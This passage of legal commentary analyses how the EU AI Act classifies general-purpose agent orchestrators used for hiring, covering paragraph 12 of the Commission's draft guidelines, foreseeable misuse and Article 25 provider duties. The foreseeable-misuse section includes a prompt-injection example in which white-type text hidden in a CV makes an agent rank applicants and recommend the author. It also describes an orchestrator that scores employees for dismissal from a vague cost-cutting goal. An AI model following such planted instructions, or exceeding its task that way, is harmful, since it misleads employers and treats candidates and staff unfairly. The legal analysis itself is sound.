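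Other business groups object more to the principle's vagueness than to the principle itself. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry says that paragraph 12 makes it difficult to distinguish an intended purpose from a reasonably foreseeable misuse, which by definition lies outside that purpose. It also notes that uses change over time, so nobody can define them all in advance. It asks for sample wording, examples of systems on both sides of the line, a simple self-assessment template and a checklist of the minimum information that a description of purpose must contain. These could help a small company, which would otherwise have to guess how much detail the word "concretely" requires.

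ACT, which represents small developers, accepts the standard in paragraph 12. It wants the Commission to confirm that a narrow product built on a general-purpose model stays outside the high-risk class if its provider clearly limits the purpose in all its materials, which the paragraph already seems to support. ACT's position also suggests that paragraph 12 would be harder on vendors of general orchestrators, who market their products for the wide range of tasks they can do, than on the developer of an invoice tool, who can state a narrow purpose without losing customers.

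### The reply to the objection

Abel Dantas replies in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*. He represents coop.tech, a Portuguese technology cooperative, on the AI Act Advisory Forum. The forum gives the Commission's AI Office independent advice and has about 180 members, including OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. Dantas wrote his reply after the forum's first meeting, where members discussed the draft guidelines.

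Dantas considers the industry's argument a straw man. In his reading, a system is high-risk under paragraph 12 only if its provider presents it as able to do anything and does not genuinely exclude the high-risk uses. Providers can meet the obligations for the high-risk parts alone, meet them for the whole system, or build a version that really closes off those uses. They cannot sell an unrestricted system for every purpose and skip the obligations.

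He also rejects the claim that providers cannot restrict their products. His example is ChatGPT, which refuses to explain how to make a bomb even though its training data contain the necessary knowledge. The comparison is helpful but only partly convincing, because a request for bomb-making instructions usually looks dangerous, whereas a request to rank forty people by experience looks like ordinary office work. The problem is worse for an orchestrator, whose ranking subagent may receive only a table and a list of criteria. A vendor that tried to block use of its product for hiring might also block a manager who wanted to choose conference speakers.

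BSA's argument still fails despite this difficulty, because a provider can satisfy paragraph 12 without perfect blocking. The first option Dantas gives is more doubtful, because the Commission treats the whole system as high-risk once its intended purpose includes a high-risk use. A provider therefore couldn't comply for the hiring part alone. It could instead sell a separate hiring version, with its own documents and conformity assessment, and exclude hiring from the general product.

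The reply reflects a concern about what would happen without paragraph 12. If only an express mention of hiring made a system high-risk, the vendor could delete the word from its website and keep the same product and customers. It would then escape the high-risk duties, leaving candidates with less protection, while a competitor that honestly advertised candidate ranking would have to test and register its product.

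Industry groups answer that the Act would then place the duties on the company that uses the system for hiring. CADE reports that a civil-society group, the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, also wants that company's role clarified and asked the Commission to specify when deployers that change a system's intended purpose take over the provider's responsibilities. But a firm with one vacancy would struggle to assess a ranking system that it didn't build. BSA rightly stresses that vendors may be unable to see how customers use their products, but the customer knows even less about how the orchestrator divides the work or how its subagents treat a foreign degree.

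Paragraph 12 seems justified for a vendor whose own materials invite customers to delegate any office task. Where a vendor has said little, the Commission would have a stronger case if it required some positive sign that the vendor's presentation of the system covers the kind of work in question.

Paragraph 12 may also be too easy to satisfy. A careful vendor could exclude every Annex III use in its terms, manual and website, remove the recruitment agency from its success stories, and leave the software unchanged. When the manager typed "fill the analyst post by Friday", the orchestrator would still start a subagent to rank the candidates, and nobody would have tested its ranking. Under the Council's 2022 text, the exclusion could have failed if the vendor had reason to expect such requests. Under paragraph 12, it would probably hold, and the ranking would be a use outside the intended purpose.

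## Is an unplanned hiring task a foreseeable misuse?

If the vendor has consistently excluded hiring but its orchestrator ranks the applicants for the analyst post, the ranking is outside the product's intended purpose. Some such uses are "reasonably foreseeable misuse" under the Act, and an unplanned task can qualify if a careful vendor should have expected it. But foreseeable misuse adds to a vendor's duties only if its product is high-risk for some other reason.

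### The wording of Article 3(13)

Article 3(13) of the EU AI Act sets two conditions for reasonably foreseeable misuse. The use must fall outside the system's intended purpose, and it must be one that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction" with another system, which can itself be an AI system. The Digital Omnibus did not change this wording.

Someone can misuse a system in this sense without acting in bad faith or giving it an unusual task. The intended purpose includes the conditions of use, so an employer misuses a candidate-ranking tool if the manual requires a recruiter to check every shortlist and nobody does. The misuse also doesn't have to be likely, because the definition covers anything that "may result" from foreseeable behaviour.

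The definition leaves open how precisely the provider has to foresee the use. The vendor could not have known that this firm would need an analyst on that Monday, but anyone who sells office software can foresee that some customer will use it to rank job applicants. The test must use the more general description, because otherwise a provider could make any use unforeseeable by describing it in enough detail.

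Under Recital 65 of the EU AI Act, providers should cover uses that they can expect from "readily predictable human behaviour", given the characteristics of the particular system. An orchestrator works out the subtasks by itself, so its provider should expect users to state a goal and leave the rest to the product. "Readily predictable" sounds stricter than "reasonably foreseeable", but a recital cannot narrow the article it explains, and ranking candidates probably meets either standard.

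The words about other AI systems fit an orchestrator that gives work to another company's agent. The agent's seller has to consider how other software might use it, as well as how people might. Misuse caused by another system almost certainly has to be reasonably foreseeable too, since the term being defined is "reasonably foreseeable misuse". On a very literal reading, "reasonably foreseeable" could apply only to the human behaviour, and any misuse caused by another system would count, however bizarre.

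These words fit the original analyst post less well. The vendor's orchestrator and its three subagents are probably one AI system, so no other system is involved when the orchestrator assigns a subagent to rank the candidates. The misuse would have to result from human behaviour, here the manager's request. The ranking does result from her request in the ordinary causal sense, even though she never mentioned one.

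Under the European Commission's paragraph 75, two companies' agents can count as one system because of their joint outputs. The exchange between them then becomes internal to that system, but it would be odd if neither company had to consider it. The sensible solution is for each provider to assess the product it sold and treat the other company's agent as another system.

### Foreseeable use in other product law

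Machinery law used the phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse" long before the AI Act. The Machinery Directive of 2006 defines it as use that is not intended in the instructions but may result from readily predictable human behaviour, such as a worker reaching past a guard to clear a jam. The Machinery Regulation of 2023, which replaces the Directive in January 2027, takes the same approach. The AI Act's definition also covers misuse that may result from interaction with other systems, and it judges misuse against everything the provider has published about the system's purpose, including advertising.

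A larger difference is that machinery law applies to a press because it is a machine, so the manufacturer has to consider foreseeable misuse from the start. Nobody first has to show that the press was intended for a dangerous job.

The General Product Safety Regulation of 2023 gives foreseeability a larger role. It covers products that consumers are likely to use under reasonably foreseeable conditions, even if the maker did not intend them for consumers. These products must be safe under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use. The maker of an industrial cleaning fluid therefore can't avoid the Regulation by printing "for professional use" on the bottle if households are likely to use it. If Annex III of the AI Act worked this way, a foreseeable hiring use would make the orchestrator high-risk whatever its vendor's documents said.

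The Product Liability Directive of 2024 concerns compensation after harm has occurred. It treats software as a product and applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, which according to the Directive's preamble includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. The court must also consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it. An orchestrator that sends tasks to outside agents would be such a product. However, a rejected applicant would rarely benefit, because the Directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination or a lost salary by itself.

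### What foreseeability adds for a high-risk system

Under the EU AI Act, foreseeability matters after a system has been classified as high-risk. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout the system's life. For example, if a company sells a tool for ranking job applicants, and it is foreseeable that some employers will feed it their staff files to decide whom to dismiss, the company must assess the risks of that use too.

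The provider first identifies the risks of the intended use, such as unfair rankings of applicants. Second, it evaluates the risks that may emerge both in that use and under foreseeable misuse, so it considers the dismissals at this step. Third, it evaluates other risks that appear in the data it collects once the tool is on the market. Finally, it adopts measures to deal with them all.

Although the drafting is awkward, the better reading is that the provider also has to reduce the risk of unfair dismissals, for example by making the tool reject the files of current employees. Read alone, Article 9(2)(d) would let the provider evaluate this risk and then do nothing about it, because it requires measures against the risks identified under point (a), which concerns only the intended purpose. But Article 9(5) requires the provider to eliminate or reduce, as far as technically feasible, the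 risks "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2", and these include the risks of misuse. Recital 65 also mentions mitigation measures for foreseeable misuse.

The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Recital 65 adds that dealing with foreseeable misuse should not require additional training of the system, although it encourages providers to consider such training. The testing rules in Article 9 refer to the intended purpose, so the provider doesn't have to measure how well its tool selects people for dismissal. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, a legal article, proposes adjusting the Act's main requirements to the severity and uncertainty of the risks. Under that approach, addressing misuse for dismissals would deserve considerable effort, because people could lose their income.

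Article 13 of the EU AI Act also requires the provider's instructions for use to warn customers of any known or foreseeable circumstance, including foreseeable misuse, that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 14 requires human oversight that aims to prevent or minimise the same risks. For the ranking tool, this could mean warning customers against using it on current staff and giving a personnel officer a way to stop it.

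These duties would be extensive for an orchestrator that was high-risk because its vendor sold it for hiring. The vendor would have to consider every other sensitive task, such as credit scoring or marking exams, that customers or other software might foreseeably give the orchestrator.

### Misuse outside the high-risk class

Articles 9, 13 and 14 apply only to high-risk systems, and Article 6(2) does not make a system high-risk merely because somebody might misuse it. If the vendor has effectively excluded hiring, it has no duty under those articles to evaluate the risk to the candidates, warn the firm or give the manager a way to intervene, even though the ranking in the analyst example may be an obvious case of foreseeable misuse.

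This result is hard to defend from the candidates' point of view. A company that sells a ranking tool has to consider its possible use in dismissals, while the vendor of a general orchestrator may not have to consider hiring at all, even if its product ranks far more people.

Nannini and colleagues point out that agents below the high-risk threshold are still subject to the transparency duties in Article 50 and to the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. The firm must also comply with data protection and discrimination law. None of these rules requires the vendor to test how its orchestrator ranks applicants before selling it.

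In 2026, the European Parliament and Council dealt with a similar problem elsewhere in the Act when they used the Digital Omnibus to ban AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Many image generators can produce such material although their providers never intended it. The new Article 5(1a) therefore prohibits a provider from marketing a system not only if producing the material is its intended purpose. It also prohibits marketing a system if its design or capabilities make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can obtain without major technical changes, and the provider has not built in reasonable and adequate safeguards.

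William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) says that the second case is the relevant one for general-purpose image, video and audio tools, and that capability alone is not enough. The law firm also expects that a provider relying only on contractual terms would struggle to show that its safeguards were adequate. The Omnibus also lists technical measures, including refusal training, filters and abuse detection. By contrast, a vendor can take its orchestrator out of the high-risk class with consistently worded documents alone.

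Adding a second case of this kind to Article 6(2) would change the result for the analyst post. The vendor could test its product before launch by entering "fill the analyst post by Friday" a hundred times. If the orchestrator usually ranked the candidates, the hiring use would be foreseeable and reproducible, and the product would be high-risk unless the vendor had effective safeguards. But the Omnibus added no such rule to Article 6(2), although it amended other parts of Article 6, and the Commission's guidelines can't add one.

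Hiring can reasonably be treated differently from abusive images, which a provider can try to block in every case because nobody may lawfully use its product to make them. Ranking applicants is lawful, and many firms will do it with products that comply with the Act. This difference justifies a different remedy, such as a duty to warn or to test, but it is not a reason to exempt a vendor that can foresee the use from any duty.

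### The conflict between paragraphs 10 and 12

In paragraph 10 of its draft guidelines, the European Commission distinguishes the intended use from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is "by definition" outside the intended purpose. In paragraph 12, on broadly marketed systems, it includes high-risk uses in the intended purpose if the provider has not consistently excluded them, "in particular" if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

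Read together, the two paragraphs can be circular. Suppose a vendor offers help with "any office task" and excludes nothing. Deciding whether ranking candidates is a misuse requires knowing the product's intended purpose, and determining that purpose under paragraph 12 requires considering whether ranking candidates is foreseeable. Because it is foreseeable, it belongs to the intended purpose and cannot be a misuse.

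The best approach is to treat foreseeability as two separate tests, applied in a fixed order. The first concerns only what the provider has published. If those materials are broad enough to include hiring and do not limit it, hiring is an intended use. In this test, foreseeability only helps interpret general words. For example, "any office task" in an advertisement for small businesses would naturally include sorting CVs, but probably not assessing asylum applications, even though that is also office work.

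The second test applies only to uses outside this description. Such a use is a foreseeable misuse if the provider could reasonably expect it. An orchestrator sold only for travel bookings would therefore not become a hiring system, even if its vendor knew that some customers would try it on CVs. If the vendor excluded hiring but its own website contradicted that, the exclusion would fail the first test and the vendor couldn't call the use a misuse.

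Paragraph 12 allows this reading, because its sentence about foreseeable uses refers back to a broad presentation without limits. The reading also fits Article 5(1a), where the legislators listed the intended purpose and the foreseeable outcome as alternatives. If every foreseeable use were already intended, the second alternative would be unnecessary. This argument is not conclusive, because the second alternative also covers providers that have excluded the use in their documents. But it suggests that foreseeability should not replace the provider's description.

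The Commission writes that the intended purpose "will be deemed" to include high-risk uses, which sounds more like assigning the provider an intention than establishing that it had one. The two tests still give no clear answer for a vendor whose website shows only a product name, a price and a picture of an accountant. A provider in doubt can ask the Commission's AI Act service desk or a market surveillance authority.

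Nannini and colleagues, who wrote before the draft appeared, give foreseeability a larger role. They say providers should first ask what deployers will use the agent for and "what uses are reasonably foreseeable". They suggest that a company building a general-purpose agent platform should either restrict the platform's purpose, both by contract and technically, or design for the strictest tier of regulation it can foresee under Article 3(13). A company that does neither risks becoming responsible as the provider of a high-risk system because of what a customer does.

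This overstates the law. Article 3(13) defines foreseeable misuse, but Article 6(2) does not use that definition to classify systems. Nannini and colleagues also write that a provider must still assess foreseeable misuse under Article 9(2)(b) when a customer changes the system's purpose. This can be true only if the provider's own product was already high-risk, because Article 9 applies only to high-risk systems.

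The advice is still sensible. A vendor that studies what customers are likely to do will find out which uses it has to exclude in its documents. If it also restricts its product technically, as advised, it will protect candidates better than the wording of paragraph 12 requires.

### Four ways a hiring task can arise

The table applies the two tests to four versions of the hiring task. In the first three versions, the result depends partly on whether the orchestrator's vendor has described its product broadly or consistently excluded hiring. In the fourth, the vendor's description does not affect the result.

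| How the task arises | Broad description, no exclusion | Hiring consistently excluded |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a ranking | Intended use | Foreseeable misuse |
| The user gives a broad goal and the orchestrator derives the ranking | Intended use | Probably foreseeable misuse |
| The orchestrator uses a subagent whose provider forbids hiring | Intended use of the orchestrator, probably foreseeable misuse of the subagent | Probably foreseeable misuse of both |
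| Hostile content redirects the agent | Foreseeable misuse if the attack is of a familiar kind, otherwise neither | The same |

**The user asks for a ranking.** If a manager types "rank these forty applicants" into a product intended for any office task, the request fairly clearly falls within the intended purpose. If the vendor has excluded hiring, the request falls outside that purpose but is easy to predict, because people tend to use a general tool for whatever work they have. The exclusion is also evidence that the vendor foresaw this use. The firm may have changed the product's purpose by making the request, which is a separate matter under Article 25.

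The result could be different for a narrow product. If a travel assistant accepts only dates and destinations, and an employee finds a way to make it compare CVs, that use is neither intended nor easy to predict. The vendor of an assistant that accepts any file and any request should expect some people to use it to compare CVs.

Suppose the manager types "fill the analyst post by Friday" and the orchestrator adds the step of ranking the applicants. If the vendor described the product broadly, this is again a use the vendor intended, especially if it advertised that the product works out the necessary steps itself.

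If the vendor has excluded hiring, the task is probably a foreseeable misuse. The ranking results from the manager's request, which is human behaviour that is easy to foresee. Article 3(13) does not require the user to want the particular use that results. The vendor can run typical requests before the sale and see how often a ranking appears. This weakens any objection that it could not predict which subtasks the orchestrator would choose, although agents with the same starting point sometimes take different routes.

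The classification is less certain if the manager types "cut the department's costs by Friday" and the orchestrator begins to score employees for dismissal. She has used the product for an ordinary budget task, and the software has turned it into an Annex III use. This seems more like a fault in the product than misuse by her, and an authority could reasonably doubt that a vendor has excluded personnel decisions if its own orchestrator starts them without being asked. Still, if such requests often lead to employee scoring in tests, the use meets the definition of foreseeable misuse, because the definition depends on what the provider could expect and not on whether the manager is at fault.

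**The subagent's provider forbids use for hiring.** Suppose the orchestrator finds an agent that another company sells for comparing suppliers' bids. The company has excluded use for hiring in all its documents. The orchestrator sends the agent a table of candidates in the same format as a table of bids, and the agent ranks them by merit.

Ranking candidates is part of the intended purpose of a broadly described orchestrator but outside that of the bid agent. If the orchestrator gives the bid agent this task, the misuse results from interaction with another AI system, as Article 3(13) describes. It is also foreseeable if the company offers the agent for other agents to use, since it must expect some of them to send the wrong kind of work. The case for foreseeability would be weaker if the company sold the agent only to purchasing departments and the orchestrator got access through an unintended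 connection.

If the agent could not recognise the hiring task, perhaps because the table contained only numbers and the letters A to F, that helps to show that the company didn't intend the use. But the use can still be foreseeable, because the company can predict that some callers will remove the labels.

The company's duties depend on how its own product is classified. The bid agent is not high-risk, so Article 9 does not require the company to take candidates into account. If the orchestrator had instead sent the table to a consumer credit-scoring agent to judge which candidates were reliable, that agent's provider would have had to evaluate the misuse and warn against it, because its product was already high-risk.

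**Hostile content redirects the agent.** Language models can mistake text in a document for an instruction. Attackers exploit this by hiding commands in web pages, emails or files, a technique known as prompt injection. Suppose a firm asks its orchestrator only to file unsolicited CVs by date. One CV contains an instruction in white type to compare all the applicants and recommend this one to the head of department. The agent follows the instruction and ranks the applicants, which the firm never asked it to do.

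This is not an intended use, however broadly the vendor has described its product. An offer to help customers with any office task covers only those customers' tasks, and this instruction came from an outsider whom neither the vendor nor the firm had invited to use the product.

It is less clear whether this counts as misuse. The applicant is not a deployer, because he doesn't use the system under his own authority. But Article 3(13) refers to the use of a system without specifying the user, and hiding a sentence in a CV is human behaviour. *Risk Management System*, an engineering guide to Article 9, states that the duty to assess risks covers a malicious actor's use of a system outside its intended purpose. Article 9 has no separate category for malicious actors, so the guide is right only if their behaviour is reasonably foreseeable. It probably is in the filing example, because the attack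 is of a familiar kind and an applicant has an obvious reason to try it.

If the attacker used a previously unknown method, or if hidden text in a restaurant menu made an AI travel agent rank the firm's applicants, the task would be neither an intended use nor a foreseeable misuse. Article 15 addresses such attacks more directly by requiring high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use or outputs. But the filing orchestrator might not be high-risk, in which case its vendor would have no duty under Article 9 or Article 15 to guard against the sentence in white type.

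## When does the company using the agents become the provider?

If the vendor has effectively excluded hiring, the firm that wants an analyst may itself owe the provider's duties for the ranking. Article 25 of the AI Act makes a deployer a provider if it changes another company's system in certain ways, and the ordinary definition of a provider covers a firm that builds a system for its own use. Both rules are written for a firm that has changed or built a system, but the manager in the analyst example only typed a sentence and opened a mailbox.

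A provider has much heavier duties than a deployer, including a conformity assessment before anyone uses the system.

In a footnote to its May 2026 draft, the European Commission announced separate guidelines on Article 25, with examples of when a company takes over the provider's role. The Commission does not appear to have published them by late 2026.

### The three cases in Article 25(1)

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* reproduces the current text, including the Digital Omnibus changes. A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three cases.

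Under point (a), the firm becomes the provider if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service. If it bought the recruitment-software company's ranking agent and offered it to its subsidiaries as "Talent Finder", it would become the provider even if it didn't change the software. The two companies can allocate the obligations differently by contract. Points (b) and (c) don't mention this option, so a firm that falls under them can pay the vendor to do the work but presumably remains responsible for it.

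Under point (b), it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk afterwards.

Under point (c), the company becomes the provider if it modifies the intended purpose of a system that "has not been classified as high-risk", including a general-purpose system, so that the system becomes high-risk. Only point (c) can apply to the analyst post if the vendor has excluded hiring, because the orchestrator was not high-risk before the manager used it.

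If the vendor instead advertised help with any office task, it is probably already the provider of a high-risk system. Using the product as advertised does not make the firm the provider under point (c), because that point requires the firm to have modified the product's purpose. This holds even if the vendor wrongly treated the product as low-risk and argues that the firm took over the duties because nobody had "classified" the product as high-risk.

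### Building a hiring workflow for one's own use

A firm can become a provider without Article 25. Suppose its IT department connects a language model to the mailbox for job applications, writes prompts for extracting information, ranking applicants and rejecting them, and gives the resulting system to the personnel office. The firm has built a hiring system and is its provider. Its own instructions define the system's intended purpose, so an authority doesn't have to show that the firm modified the intended purpose of someone else's system.

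The European Commission's final guidelines on Article 50, *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), give a similar example. A company or public authority is a provider if it develops a chatbot in-house and puts it into service under its own name for its own use. An internal workflow may have no product name, but a firm that builds a system, runs it for its own staff and attributes it to nobody else presumably puts it into service under its own name.

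It can be hard to tell building a system from using one. In the same guidelines, the European Commission treats the seller of an AI agent as the provider even when customers integrate the agent into their existing processes, as long as the integration requires no modifications or additional components. A company that modifies an existing system, for instance by training it on new data, and puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider of a new system. On this approach, connecting the orchestrator to a mailbox is ordinary use. Adding a ranking prompt, a table of scoring weights and a script that runs whenever an application arrives seems closer to building something new. The Commission was discussing transparency duties, but it was interpreting the same definition of a provider.

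Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems, discusses a comparable recruiting tool in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE). In his example, a company licenses a general-purpose system, sends it a job description and a batch of CVs with a fixed prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist. Schnurr considers the company a provider under Article 25(1)(c) because it changed the system's purpose, even though it made no technical changes.

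The company would be the provider under either rule, but which rule applies affects what it can ask of the vendor. Under Article 25(1)(c), the vendor is the original provider and may have to help the company under Article 25(2). If the company has built a new system, the vendor is a supplier, and Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between them.

Neither rule makes the firm the provider of the underlying language model. Nannini and colleagues report that, under the Commission's non-binding guidance, a firm becomes that provider when it fine-tunes the model with more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. An ordinary employer would use far less.

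### How a deployer can modify a purpose

Article 25(1)(c) is awkward to apply because it refers to a deployer changing a system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends. Since a deployer cannot change what the provider intended, the provision makes sense only if a deployer can replace the provider's purpose with its own. The Act does not specify what counts as doing so.

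A company probably does not become the provider just by using a system outside its purpose. The Act calls this misuse, and Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to plan for misuse by its customers. A customer becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, and changing the system's purpose can count as a substantial modification. If every misuse changed the purpose, an employer that fed staff files into a candidate-ranking tool would become its provider, and it would be odd to require the original provider to plan for that misuse too. A modification therefore seems to require a decision about what the system is for, beyond a single use that breaks the instructions.

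A standing configuration easily meets this test. If the personnel office saves the instruction "rank every new application against the job advertisement", or the firm adopts a policy of shortlisting with the orchestrator, somebody at the firm has decided that the system is for hiring, and the decision applies to future vacancies. This is true even if the configuration is one sentence on a settings page.

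A single prompt is harder to classify. A manager who types "rank these forty applicants" has deliberately chosen an Annex III use, and Article 25(1)(c) sets no minimum duration. The applicants are affected as much as they would be by a permanent tool. But the orchestrator may book a meeting room a minute later, and it is strained to say that its purpose changed and then changed back. A provider must also complete a conformity assessment before the system is used, so the manager would need one before submitting the prompt. The better view is that one such prompt is a misuse, but that repeated prompts can amount to a change of purpose.

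Repeated uses have to be counted across the whole company. In its Article 50 guidelines, the European Commission says that employees acting under a company's instructions and control are not separate deployers. So if forty managers each rank one set of applicants, the company is a single deployer that has ranked applicants forty times.

Schnurr describes how this can happen gradually. A company licenses a general assistant for all its staff. Personnel staff still screen and rank candidates by hand, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it for systematic comparisons of candidates' skills, experience and degrees. He finds it unclear whether this makes the company a provider and asks the Commission to address systems that come to support high-risk purposes through everyday use rather than a deliberate decision.

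Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers and undermine the Act's risk-based approach. CERRE's series received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though the views are his own. His concern is reasonable for the summaries but less persuasive for the comparisons, which may shape a shortlist as much as a purpose-built tool would. A practical test would be whether the firm knows its staff regularly use the assistant for comparisons and lets them continue.

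If the manager types only "fill the analyst post by Friday", nobody at the firm has asked for a ranking. Whether the firm has modified the purpose then depends on whether the orchestrator's choice counts as the firm's.

### Attributing the orchestrator's choice to the firm

Companies are generally responsible for work they delegate. The manager set the goal, gave the orchestrator access to the applications and received the shortlist, and she could have asked for a plan first. If a vague request protected the firm, managers would learn to type "fill the post" instead of "rank the candidates" and get the same list without the duties.

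The Article 50 guidelines give this view some support. They define a deployer by its responsibility for how a system is used, and this responsibility extends to the system's outputs. According to the European Commission, a company can have this responsibility without technical control if it decides "for what purposes and how to use the AI system", including in decentralised workflows. Jones Walker also notes that the guidelines require an AI agent to disclose the person on whose behalf it acts, because that person has delegated authority to it and is accountable for the consequences. An orchestrator that wrote to a candidate would therefore have to name the firm.

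Data protection authorities take a similar position. Nannini and colleagues report that the Spanish authority's February 2026 guidance on agents still attributes data processing to the organisation that deploys the agent and determines the purposes and essential means of the processing. The Dutch authority warned the same month that organisations remain fully accountable for highly autonomous agents.

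But the Commission's test can also support the firm. The manager decided on the purpose in a broad sense, while the orchestrator decided how to achieve it. In one of the Commission's examples, a company that commissions an advertisement is not a deployer when it doesn't decide whether or how the agency uses AI. The firm could argue that it also commissioned a result and left the method to others.

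This comparison is weak because an advertising agency, unlike an orchestrator, is a legal person and can be the deployer itself. The firm also knew that it was using AI, and it chose the product.

A better argument for the firm is that all this concerns only the use of a system. The Article 50 guidelines help to identify who deploys a system, and the firm was plainly the deployer of the orchestrator. But Article 25(1)(c) also requires a modification of the system's purpose, and being responsible for a use does not prove that the user made such a modification. The comparison with data protection law is limited in the same way. An organisation can find a legal basis for processing the applicants' data without knowing how the orchestrator works, but it can't write technical documentation for software whose inner workings it has never seen.

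The vendor also had more influence over the choice than the firm did. It designed how the orchestrator divides a goal into tasks, and it could have tested what the orchestrator does when a customer asks it to fill a post. Making the firm the provider would give the vendor less reason to run that test.

Schnurr considers a general-purpose system that gains the ability to plan, reason and use outside tools, and then takes part in high-risk activities although "no operator has explicitly deployed it" for them. He thinks Article 25(1)(c) is "not well-suited" to a system whose effective purpose emerges from its own behaviour. He reaches no firm answer on whether the company using such a system becomes its provider, and asks the Commission to clarify how responsibility should be divided between the agent's provider and the operator in whose environment the agent acts.

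The firm's responsibilities as user and as provider can reasonably start at different times. It should answer for the ranking as its own use from Monday, since ranking is an ordinary step in filling a post. It should become the provider only once it has adopted hiring as a purpose of the system. If the manager sees that the orchestrator ranks candidates and gives it the next vacancy as well, she can no longer attribute that use to the software alone. This test leaves Monday's candidates without a provider to protect them, and the Act does not spell it out. But it would stop firms from avoiding provider status for long by writing vague prompts.

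It would not cover every broad goal. If the manager asked the orchestrator to cut costs and the orchestrator scored employees for dismissal, the firm would have a good argument that it never adopted that purpose, provided it stopped the scoring when it found out. If the firm dismissed the employees with the lowest scores, that argument would be hard to maintain.

### What the original vendor still owes

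When the firm becomes the provider under Article 25(1), the vendor stops being the provider of "that specific AI system". The phrase presumably means the orchestrator as the firm uses it, because the vendor remains responsible for the product it sells to other customers.

Article 25(2) still requires the vendor to cooperate closely with the firm. It has to supply the necessary information and the technical access and other assistance that the firm can reasonably expect, especially for the conformity assessment. The Digital Omnibus amended this paragraph, and the AI Act Service Desk text now lists three forms of help that the vendor must give where relevant:

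- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

For the analyst post, the vendor might have to explain how the orchestrator writes instructions for its subagents, disclose that it often misreads foreign degrees, and give the firm a test account. The firm would need all three to find out why one candidate ranked above another.

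Before the amendment took effect, Schnurr asked for this kind of detail about documentation and access, and the list provides some of it. He also points out that the Act does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. A vendor with thousands of customers may not know which of them it has to help.

The vendor does not have to give any of this help if it has "clearly specified" that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A clause that excludes hiring from the system's intended purpose can also release the vendor from helping a firm that uses the product for hiring anyway. In the analyst example, a firm that became the provider almost by accident would have to assess the orchestrator without the vendor's documentation, and would have little choice but to stop using it for hiring.

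The exception in Article 25(2) is best read as releasing the vendor only from the duty to cooperate and hand over documentation, since that is the only duty it goes on to mention. Read literally, it would mean that none of Article 25(2) applies, including the sentence that ends the original provider's role. Only a vendor that forbade high-risk use would then remain a provider alongside the firm, which can't be right because it would penalise the more cautious vendor.

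The Act does not specify what counts as a clear prohibition. Schnurr asks where the vendor has to put it and whether technical safeguards have to back it up. Article 25(2)'s "clearly specified" standard may be easier to meet than the Commission's draft, which requires consistency across all materials to exclude high-risk uses. Suppose the vendor's terms forbid using the system for hiring but its website advertises that use. The website would already have made the vendor the provider of a high-risk system, so Article 25(2) would never apply, even if the prohibition in the terms were clear enough.

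### When a subagent comes from a third party

Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for use in it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. Suppliers that make tools or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, except when they supply general-purpose AI models. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements.

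A written agreement works when the provider chooses its suppliers in advance. A vendor that sells an orchestrator for recruitment can sign an agreement with the company whose agent reads the CVs. The agreement might cover error rates for different languages, notice of updates and access for testing.

The requirement for a written agreement between a high-risk provider and its suppliers works badly when the orchestrator finds a subagent while the system is running. The provider and the subagent's supplier may be unaware of each other and so have agreed on nothing. Standard terms on a marketplace for agents might count as a written agreement, but only if they specified the help that a high-risk provider needs. A general promise of "reasonable support" would probably fall short. A cautious provider of a high-risk orchestrator would therefore let it choose only from a list of subagents whose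 suppliers had already signed an agreement.

The duty can also reach a supplier that has forbidden the use of its product for hiring, as the seller of the bid-comparison agent had. Schnurr observes that Article 25(4), unlike Article 25(2), contains no exception for a company that has forbidden high-risk use. The seller might therefore owe assistance if another company's orchestrator used the agent to rank candidates. Nannini and colleagues similarly warn that companies building general agent platforms could face assistance duties as suppliers.

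Article 25(4) operates through an agreement, so such a duty would be hard to enforce against a company that had refused to supply its product for this purpose. A more workable reading is that the high-risk provider must obtain the agreement or leave the component out. If the orchestrator called the bid agent against the agent's terms, the fault would then lie mainly with the orchestrator's provider. But the text doesn't expressly limit the supplier's duty in this way.

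In the analyst example, Article 25(4) requires a written agreement only if somebody is already the provider of a high-risk system. If the orchestrator combines two companies' agents and nobody has become the provider of the resulting system, neither company has a provider to sign with.

### Substantial modification

If the firm has bought a tool that is already high-risk, such as the recruitment-software company's ranking agent, it becomes the provider under Article 25(1)(b) when it makes a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change made after the system went on the market or into service, which the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The modified system counts as new and needs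 another conformity assessment.

Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its personnel department later uses the tool to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. If the original assessment didn't anticipate these changes, they are likely to be a substantial modification.

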